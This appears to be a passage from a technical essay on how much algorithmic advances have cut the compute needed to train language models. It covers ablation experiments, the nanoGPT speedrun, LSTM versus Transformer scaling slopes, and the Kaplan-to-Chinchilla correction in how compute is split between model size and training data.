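Sanderson and colleagues ran similar tests on larger models. They used nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training copies of GPT-2, to train models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters on web text. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size nanoGPT model needs to converge. They counted how many steps each modified model took to reach the unmodified model's final loss.

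| Addition to the plain model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary positions | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The paper's headline combined gain of up to 3.5× comes from the smaller model. Sanderson and colleagues classify all three methods as compute-independent, yet the combined gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size. Unfinished runs at two sizes can't establish a trend, but they don't support assuming a 3.5× gain in large models either.

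In these tests the gains nearly multiplied. The product of the single gains is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, 5% to 7% above the measured totals. The results may differ from the Retro experiment because Sanderson and colleagues added parts to a bare model, while Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a finished one. The parts also differ, since LayerNorm mainly steadies training and rotary encoding supplies word order.

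Both teams put the combined gain from refinements like these in the low single digits. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of Sanderson's co-authors, calls such refinements "small peanuts" beside advances that need a lot of compute, such as the Transformer. The evidence for the Transformer's larger gain comes from published results, because the team didn't train an LSTM for comparison.

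FlashAttention barely changed the number of steps but cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger.

### Methods the experiments left out

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations in a field that had produced more than 40. The comment lists methods from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models with detailed public reports. For example:

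- **Multi-head latent attention** compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, which saves memory on long texts.
- **Multi-token prediction** trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, not only the next one.
- **Muon** is an optimizer that treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the size of its update in different directions.

Gundlach replied in the same thread that the paper covers 2012 to mid-2023, the period of Ho and colleagues' estimate, and that these methods fall outside it. This is a good answer for the 290-fold gap, since Muon entered the nanoGPT competition described below in October 2024 and can't explain a gain that supposedly existed by 2023. The reply doesn't show how much the newer methods have added since.

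Byrnes estimates that refinements of the core learning algorithm, beyond the Transformer itself and well-chosen hyperparameters, improved compute efficiency about 10× from 2018 to early 2026, or roughly 30% a year. The estimate combines up to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for the other methods they left out. Byrnes first estimated 3× to 5× and raised the figure after commenters on the post pointed out missing methods.

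The 2× for omitted methods is a guess by Byrnes, who admits he has no experience training language models, and it could easily be too low. If ten omitted methods gave 1.2× each and their gains multiplied, they would give a combined gain of about 6×. Closing a 290-fold gap would take about 31 such methods, all in use by mid-2023 and none interfering with another.

AI companies may also have methods that they don't publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×, and guessed that the total was about 4× a year. Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the added communication between them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the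 60%, they might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only more chips in use. This is plausible, but Byrnes, unlike Amodei, doesn't know what Anthropic has found.

Byrnes checks the estimate against nanochat, a later training program by Karpathy. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), nanochat beats GPT-2's score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes attributes the 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×), faster software (2.5×) and better data (8×). Many other sets of four factors would also multiply to 600, so the check shows only that the estimate is possible.

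### The nanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan 2024), a public competition, provides better evidence on recent methods. Contestants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the data. The model has about 124 million parameters. The first run trained on 10 billion tokens and used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, several thousand times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' ablation runs.

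| Date | Record in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Rotary positions, better learning rate |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | New activation function, other changes to the network |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of the PyTorch software |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | Attention over much longer stretches of text |
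| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Several small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 77th record |

The last row, a total speed-up of 31×, comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Comparing it with the ablations requires separating the operations saved from the time saved by running the same operations faster. By early 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens, about 1/14 of the baseline's, and 1/15 of the time, so most of the saving came from learning more from each token.

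Gundlach (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the whole competition in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, attributing a speedup of only about 1.1× to anything other than fewer FLOP. But three records alone, which spread Muon's extra work across the chips, updated PyTorch and stored numbers at lower precision, cut the time by a factor of about 1.3 without any obvious saving in operations. So either the 1.1× is a net figure that includes other changes that slowed the hardware down, or the FLOP estimates, which Gundlach had AI models make, are somewhat off.

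Engineering seems to matter more as the runs get shorter. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 19 seconds of savings to changes in the model and training method, and about 9 seconds to faster code. There was also more to gain from engineering before 2024. Gundlach uses the costs of training GPT-2 in 2019 and Karpathy's 2024 copy to estimate that software and better use of the chips saved a bit more than 2× over those five years, with large uncertainty.

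A separate optimizer track avoids the problem by counting training steps instead of seconds. In May 2026, AI agents run by the AI company Prime Intellect cut that track's record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The best run in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, about 9% fewer than 2,990. This gain is small compared with those in the main competition.

Some of the 31× came from ideas more than two years old. METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Ideas taken directly from existing research gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0×, and new inventions gave 1.6×. The early records in particular updated a 2019-style model. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6× a year in FLOP efficiency.

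Some of the gain may not carry over to larger models. Jordan concedes that methods which impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores, are unlikely to scale. At 124 million parameters, the speed-up by October 2024 was about 3.5×. Jordan also scaled that month's version up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it matched GPT-2's score on a test of common-sense sentence completion 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's copy. The two comparisons use different measures, but the smaller gain at the larger size is consistent with the shrinking gains that Sanderson and colleagues found. Muon, however, has been used in large models, including Kimi K2.

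The speedrun suggests that the ablations missed some innovations. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' results predict a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach attributes part of the difference to tricks that suit only this benchmark, and part to innovations that the paper probably overlooked. If overlooked innovations explained the whole difference, the ablations would underestimate the gain by a factor of 2.4, and the 290-fold gap would shrink to about 120-fold.

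## The LSTM and the Transformer compared at increasing scale

Overlooked refinements could account for part of the gap between the ablations and the 22,000-fold estimate. The ablations may also have tested the biggest advance, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, at too small a scale. If the Transformer's loss falls more steeply with scale than the LSTM's, the 7.9-fold gain found in the ablations understates its advantage in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained both designs at increasing sizes and compared how steeply their losses fell.

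### Three families of models

The team trained an LSTM, the older Retro Transformer and the modern Transformer from the ablations. The LSTM has a single recurrent layer and a generic design that was available in 2012. Most of its settings come from Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), who had tuned LSTMs carefully just before the Transformer replaced them. The team trained all the models on 128-token passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

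A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Both kinds of model were scaled up by widening them. The Transformers went from a width of 32 to 256, or about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and gained one layer for every 16 units of width. The LSTMs went up to a width of 384, or 20.5 million parameters, and kept a single layer. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual 20, because training too long doesn't harm the comparison, but stopping too early would miss the best loss a model of that size can reach for the compute.

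The learning rate needed separate tuning for each family. The team tried eight rates at each of 11 widths, using 5% of the normal amount of text per trial, and estimated the best rate for each width. They then fitted a power law relating the best rate to model size and used it to set the rate for every full run. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which is very little compute by the field's standards.

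To get a slope for each family, the team pooled the points from all of that family's training curves and kept a point only if no other point had a lower loss with the same compute or less. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points at 10^16 FLOP and above.

| Family | Excess loss after C FLOP | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) | 0.999 |
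| Retro Transformer | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) | 0.998 |
| LSTM | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) | 0.980 |

The small difference between these exponents has a large effect on compute. Halving the excess loss requires increasing compute by a factor of about 1,700 for the modern Transformer and about 31,000 for the LSTM.

### How the gain grows

With the LSTM as the old method and the modern Transformer as the new one, the formula for the gain function becomes

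f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold rise in C multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

| LSTM compute | Loss | Perplexity | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 5.3 | about 190 | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 7× |
| 10^17 FLOP | 4.8 | about 120 | 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 14× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 4.4 | about 80 | 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× |

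Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9× at an excess loss of 3.4 and 29× at 2.5. The constants in the first table give lower gains, 6.8× and about 24×, because rounding an exponent in the third decimal place can change the gain by a fifth.

The 7.9× figure lies within the range that both families covered in training, but the 29× figure depends on extrapolating the LSTM results. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, and the fitted line reaches an excess loss of 2.5 at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Some Transformers did reach that loss, so the 29× figure compares a trained Transformer with a hypothetical LSTM that uses about eight times as much compute as the largest one trained. The runs themselves support a gain of about 14×.

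The slopes also come from a narrow range of compute. The fit starts at 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM runs end near 10^17, so the LSTM's exponent is based on data spanning about one order of magnitude. The Transformer runs extend to about 2 × 10^17.

All of these models are very weak. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, and even the largest Transformer has a perplexity above 50. Even if the team measured the slopes correctly, they may not hold for useful models.

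The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents even though their recipes differ in four components, which suggests that the method doesn't tend to produce different slopes simply because two recipes differ. Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW also had nearly the same slope, although the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bent slightly early on.

### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

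The statistical margin on each fitted exponent is at most ±0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the real uncertainty to come from tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the dataset. Of these, the irreducible loss seems to matter least, because values from 1.6 to 2.2 change the exponents only a little. The gain grows by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold rise in compute. That factor would be 1.6 if the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25% smaller, and 2.2 if it were 25% larger.

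Tuning is a more serious problem because only the Transformer's exponent has an outside check. Porian and colleagues (2024), using the same tokenizer and similar text, found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106, a range that includes the team's 0.093. The team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. They point out that the field took years to find good ways to scale Transformers. For example, researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until Srećković and colleagues (2025) found settings that made the difference small.

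Poor tuning matters most if it gets worse with size, because the LSTM's line then looks flatter than it is. The learning-rate search could have had this effect. It covered widths from 32 to 256, so the team extrapolated the rates for the four largest LSTMs, with widths of 288 to 384. These models have the most influence on the end of the line. No evidence suggests that the extrapolated rates were bad, but the Transformers needed no extrapolation.

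The team tested two of their choices, one of which was leaving out dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training and was a standard ingredient of good LSTMs, so omitting it could have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. At a width of 64, with learning rates tuned for both versions, the LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it. Dropout mainly prevents a model from memorizing a small dataset, and a model is unlikely to memorize web text in a single pass.

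They also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer models at every size and had a flatter slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) similarly found, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, that going from two layers to four made LSTMs about 1.5% less accurate. So one layer seems to be better for plain LSTMs of this size.

One layer may not remain the better choice in bigger models. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared LSTMs and Transformers on speech and got the best results from LSTMs with one layer for every 256 units of width. By that rule, an LSTM with a width of 384 should have one or two layers, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' choice, but one ten times wider should have about 15. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs also had normalization in each layer and shortcut connections around every layer but the first, which make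 deep networks easier to train. Extending the trend line for one-layer LSTMs to much larger models therefore compares the Transformer with an LSTM that a competent developer wouldn't build.

Part of the difference in slope may come from how the models were enlarged and not from attention. In this experiment, the Transformers became deeper and did more processing per token as they grew, while the LSTMs mostly got longer vectors. At a width of 384, the LSTM's table of vocabulary vectors has 19.3 million parameters and its recurrent layer has only 1.2 million. The model also uses the table to score every candidate for the next token, so the largest LSTM probably spends more than 90% of its operations on scoring. The largest Transformer has more than half of its parameters in its 16 layers. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of their parameter counts because including it obscured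 the trend.

Sequence length can shift the result in either direction. Passages of 128 tokens give a Transformer little chance to use distant text, which is its main strength. Kaplan and colleagues trained both designs on passages of 1,024 tokens, and LSTMs fell behind on the later tokens, so longer passages would probably have increased the Transformer's advantage. However, the team's LSTM settings include a limit of 32 tokens on how far back the training signal travels. An LSTM can carry information further than that, but training doesn't directly correct it when it fails to. The Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens, so this setting favours it.

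An LSTM from around 2012 is the right reference algorithm for measuring how much the field has gained since then, but its faults make it a poor test of whether recurrent networks must scale worse than attention. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* found that one relationship between model size and performance fits both Transformers and the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, when developers train each with the best use of compute. It also found that the xLSTM's advantage in training loss grows with the length of the passages. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't seem to make performance improve more slowly with scale.

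### Evidence from speech and translation

Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon Alexa, ran the closest parallel to the language experiment. They used 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and trained models to predict the next stretch of audio from what came before. The LSTM and the Transformer had the same input and output parts and differed only in the middle. Each model trained for 300,000 updates, which was less than one pass through the data.

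The excess loss of the best LSTMs scaled as compute to the power −0.167, and that of the best Transformers to the power −0.197. Halving the excess loss therefore took 63.5 times as much compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times as much for the Transformer. Under the gain formula, these exponents mean the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.4 for each tenfold rise in compute, compared with 1.9 for text. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so the gain there was below 1.

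This study answers one of the objections to the language experiment, because its LSTMs got deeper as they grew and their slope was still flatter. But its loss measures errors in predicted sound, not probabilities of words, and the models are again small. Still, two teams working on different data found the same ordering of slopes, and under-tuning alone seems unlikely to explain both.

Published translation results cover much larger runs. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 20× to 50× from results in the paper that introduced the Transformer. The base Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of about 23×. The big Transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed similarly to another system that used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 52×.

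These figures are at best a rough guide to the LSTM comparison. The second system was an ensemble of convolutional networks, not LSTMs, and an ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models, so it takes more compute than a single good model. Gundlach and colleagues' fits would predict gains of roughly 90× and 190× at those two budgets, both about four times what the translation results show. That is respectable for a line fitted to runs hundreds of times smaller on a different task.

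Their paper makes a more favourable comparison by extending the fits to 2017 levels of compute, which gives a gain of about 77×. It describes this as slightly larger than earlier estimates, including one of 60× that it attributes to Ho and colleagues. That figure probably comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system on translation with 61 times less compute, a result Ho's team quotes. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the Transformer is 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×.

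They obtained that number by adding a constant to their statistical formula that multiplies the loss of every Transformer. The fitted constant lowers loss by 4.6%, which is equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute because loss falls so slowly with compute in their data. The constant is the same for small and large models, so the method could hardly have detected a gain that grew with scale. It gives 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× at 10^25. The comparison group also mixes LSTMs with other designs, and the team didn't control for the length of the passages. The estimate is best read as an average over the Transformers in the dataset, and its upper end of 46× overlaps with the translation figures.

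| Source | Comparison | Gain of the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text, loss of 5.3 | 7.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text, loss of 4.4, partly extrapolated | 29× |
| Droppo and Elibol | Speech | Below 1 at small sizes, growing with compute |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation | 20× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Published text models, constant gain assumed | 3.3× to 45.7× |

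### Studies that found a single slope

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, by contrast, concluded that architecture hardly changes the slope. They trained models on increasing amounts of data in four fields and let the models grow with the data. For text, they compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, which apply several transformations at each token. The exponent for how loss falls with data was about 0.066 in every case, to within 1%. They also trained character-level models with two optimizers and found exponents of 0.094 for SGD and 0.095 for Adam. Adam lowered the loss by about 5% throughout, which at that slope is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much data. They wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent."

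All the text models in that study were recurrent, because the Transformer was only months old. The result is good evidence that changing the optimizer, or the architecture within a family, shifts the line without changing its slope, which agrees with what Gundlach and colleagues found for Adam and the Retro Transformer. But the result can't show that switching from one family to another has the same effect.

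Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to a direct test. They trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs, comparing a full Transformer with a hybrid in which a Transformer processed the source sentence and an LSTM generated the translation. The same exponent fitted how loss fell with more data in both models. If the exponents are indeed the same, the weaker design needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's data to reach any given loss. Noise in the data and filtering also made little difference to the exponent, though training on machine-translated text made it worse.

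The hybrid still used a Transformer for half of its work, and the team says it doesn't know whether the result would hold for very different architectures. Bansal and colleagues also kept model size fixed and added data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues increased both, so their exponent depends on how well a design uses extra parameters as well as extra text.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the compute exponent is αβ/(α+β), where α is the parameter exponent and β is the data exponent. If an older design had the same β as their Transformers but half the α, its compute exponent would be 0.106 instead of 0.154. The newer design's gain would then grow with scale, even though both designs learn equally fast from additional data. So the findings of Bansal and colleagues and of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right, since LSTMs may benefit less than Transformers from additional parameters.

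In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens in a text fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Neither property depends on the network. Their formula has no free parameters, and it matched the exponents they measured for two styles of Transformer on two collections of text. They didn't test an LSTM, and the theory covers only the case where data is the limit, so the LSTM could again differ in how it uses parameters.

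Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents for parameters and compute are fixed too. In their account, excess loss has three parts:

- One part falls with the cube root of training time, because of the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities.
- One part falls in proportion to width, because a wider model has more room to keep different features apart.
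- One part falls in proportion to the number of layers, because the layers' errors average out.

If developers divide compute well, these combine into an exponent of 1/6, or about 0.167. Architecture and data change only the constant factors. Liu and Gore fitted this to three families of Transformers and found good agreement, but they call it a hypothesis that needs more verification.

If the LSTM obeyed the same law, the Transformer's gain over it would eventually become constant, and the fitted difference in slopes would hold only for small models. Liu and Gore say that different exponents apply early in training, while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. They take a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for this phase from Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, and put the later exponent at about 1/3. If extra parameters helped as much as extra data in the early phase, the compute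 exponent would be half the data exponent, or 0.07 to 0.095. The exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer, 0.067 and 0.093, are close to the ends of that range, and a model with a perplexity of 120 or 200 is surely in the early phase.

The same account suggests why a one-layer LSTM might do badly at scale. If the third part of the loss falls only with depth, widening the model never reduces it, and the model's line flattens as the other parts shrink. The formula comes from Transformers and may not apply to LSTMs. If it does, LSTMs with more layers should have a steeper slope at large sizes, which researchers could test.

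The Transformer's fitted line roughly matches one run outside the fitted range. The baseline run in Jordan's nanoGPT competition used about 35 times more compute than Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer. Their fit predicts a loss of 3.4 for that budget, and the baseline reached 3.28. The two runs used different web text, so the match may be partly luck. For an LSTM with the same budget, the fit predicts a loss of about 4.1. The baseline took only 45 minutes to train, so training an LSTM at that scale would be feasible, even with many attempts at tuning. If the LSTM's loss were well below 4.1, the Transformer's gain would grow more slowly than the small runs suggest.

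## Rebalancing model size and training data: from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer describe training runs that divide compute well between model size and training text. Between 2020 and 2022, the developers of the largest Transformers divided it badly, partly because the best available research misled them. Correcting the division saved compute without changing the architecture, and under the standard loss formula the saving grows with the size of the run.

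### Two rules for dividing a budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so at a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. A budget of 10^23 FLOP is enough to train 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens, or 15 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too large for its text learns much less than it could, and one that is too small runs out of capacity however much text it gets.

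Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, the Kaplan allocation, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

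Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as many of each. They estimated the exponent relating optimal model size to compute in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute from many training curves gave 0.50, training models of different sizes on the same compute budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the loss formula gave 0.46. In practice, the Chinchilla allocation has come to mean about 20 tokens per parameter.

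The Chinchilla rule is named after the model built to test it. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and stored its parameters at higher precision, so the gain may not come entirely from the new allocation. In a second test that kept more things equal, with 10^21 FLOP for each model, a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model, which is about the size that the Kaplan allocation gives. That is good evidence for the direction of the correction, but at that budget the two rules differ by less than a factor of two in model size.

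### Why the first rule overestimated the best model size

Porian and colleagues ran more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, to find out why the two studies disagreed. They reproduced the older result and then removed its suspected faults one at a time. These are their exponents for model size on one collection of web text:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
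| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

The 0.84 corresponds to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before they corrected for batch size. Their published 0.73 includes that correction, and Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they applied a similar one.

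The 2020 study left the output layer, which scores candidates for the next token, out of both model size and compute. In the replication, this omission understated the size of the largest models by roughly 10% and of the smallest by roughly 90%, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 study used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every run. For small compute budgets, that was at least as long as the entire best run. Small models needed extra text just to get past the warmup, so the best number of tokens started too high. It then grew slowly with compute, and most of each increase in compute went into parameters. The fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens per update caused a similar problem, because the best small runs then had only a few hundred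 updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the older study's learning-rate decay, which was set for a run of about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs never reached the low rates that help at the end. But matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with no decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed that the Chinchilla loss formula was correct, left the embeddings (the table of vocabulary vectors) out of the parameter count as the 2020 study had, and considered only that study's model sizes. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

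Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to the counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of it. The estimates differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected 0.73 and did not examine the warmup. The models they trained were also tiny, so the embedding table dominated them. Both papers trace the error to small models, and all the faults matter less as models grow.

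The slopes in the LSTM comparison come from equally small models. Gundlach and colleagues measured all the operations and set warmup to a tenth of each run, which avoids the counting and warmup errors. But they used one batch size for every model, so some bias of this kind could remain.

### How much compute the correction saves

To turn the correction into a compute-equivalent gain, Gundlach and colleagues treat the Chinchilla formula as the truth:

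L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then work out the gain at any compute budget C in four steps:

1. Divide C by the Kaplan allocation, which in their units gives N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27.
2. Put N and D into the formula to get the loss L.
3. Find the compute C′ that a run with the best division would need to reach the same loss, which is about 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5.
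4. Divide C by C′.

With 10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan allocation gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The limited model size adds 0.06 to the loss and the limited training data adds 0.37, for an excess loss of 0.43. The best allocation reaches the same excess loss with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a 7.3-fold compute saving.

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan allocation | Best allocation under the formula | Gain |
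|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27B parameters, 6.2B tokens | 0.23B parameters, 7.3B tokens | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.4B, 12B | 0.64B, 26B | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 7.7B, 22B | 1.8B, 91B | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 41B, 40B | 5.2B, 320B | 3.4× |
| 10^23 | 220B, 75B | 15B, 1.1T | 7.3× |
| 10^24 | 1.2T, 140B | 41B, 4.0T | 18× |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla allocations are nearly the same at 10^19 FLOP, which is within the range the 2020 study covered, so switching to Chinchilla's saves almost no compute there. They differ more at smaller and larger training budgets. At 10^17 FLOP, the Kaplan allocation makes the model too small, and switching reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5.

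Both columns use the same Transformer, with the same best achievable exponent of about 0.154, but a developer who follows the Kaplan rule moves further from the best division as compute grows. In a very large run under the Kaplan allocation, nearly all the excess loss comes from the shortage of text, because the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, compared with C^0.55 under the best division. A well-divided run can therefore reach the same loss with compute that grows as C to the power 0.27/0.55, or about C^0.49, so the factor by which it saves compute grows as C^0.51. That is about a threefold increase for each tenfold rise in compute, though the savings in the table are still growing slightly more slowly than that at 10^24.

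Gundlach and colleagues also give a simplified power law, 6.13 × 10^−12 · C^0.508, for budgets from roughly 10^23 FLOP upward, but it is too inaccurate to rely on there. It gives a gain of about 3 at 10^23 FLOP, where their full formula gives 7.3, and 9.5 at 10^24, where the full formula gives 18. The power law leaves out the penalty for too small a model, which is only 13% of the excess loss at 10^23. But the full formula raises excess loss to the power 6.5, so leaving out that 13% cuts the gain by more than half.

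The same sensitivity makes the table itself fragile, since small errors in the constants become large errors in the gain.

### How secure the constants are

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, and refitted the formula. Their constants differ a good deal from the published ones, especially for text:

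L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" gives two reasons why its refitted constants differ from the ones Hoffmann and colleagues published. The more important one, which the original team confirmed, is that the fitting software stopped before it found the best values. The other is rounding. Writing the exponent for text as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the predicted loss from limited training text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The refitted constants give about 20.

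Gundlach and colleagues use the rounded constants, so their gains are probably too high. Their version of the Kaplan allocation also seems to inflate the gains. Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule in terms of the least compute a run could use, with very small batches, and noted that a run at their preferred batch size uses twice as much. At 10^21 FLOP, the rule gives 4.68 billion parameters with that factor of two, which is the figure Hoffmann and colleagues report, and the 7.7 billion in the table above without it.

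Repeating the derivation with each correction shrinks the gain considerably:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain as published | With refitted constants | With refitted constants and the factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| 10^23 | 7.3× | 3.9× | 2.2× |
| 10^24 | 18× | 7.7× | 3.9× |

The gain still grows with compute in every column. Gundlach and colleagues count a 3.7× gain toward their total for 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This falls to 2.3× with the refitted constants and 1.5× with both corrections.

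The formula may also be inaccurate at the low ratios of tokens to parameters that the Kaplan allocation produces. At 10^23 FLOP, that allocation gives about 0.34 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit because the formula didn't fit them. Some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and nobody knows why. If runs with so few tokens per parameter really are that bad, the true gain at the top of the table is larger than the formula predicts.

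*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that when the Chinchilla formula is fitted just to runs that divide compute well between model size and training data, it explains on average only 78% of the variation in loss among runs that divide it badly. The original fit included runs with many different ratios of data to model size, which should reduce this problem. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that extrapolates better than Chinchilla's in most of the paper's tests.

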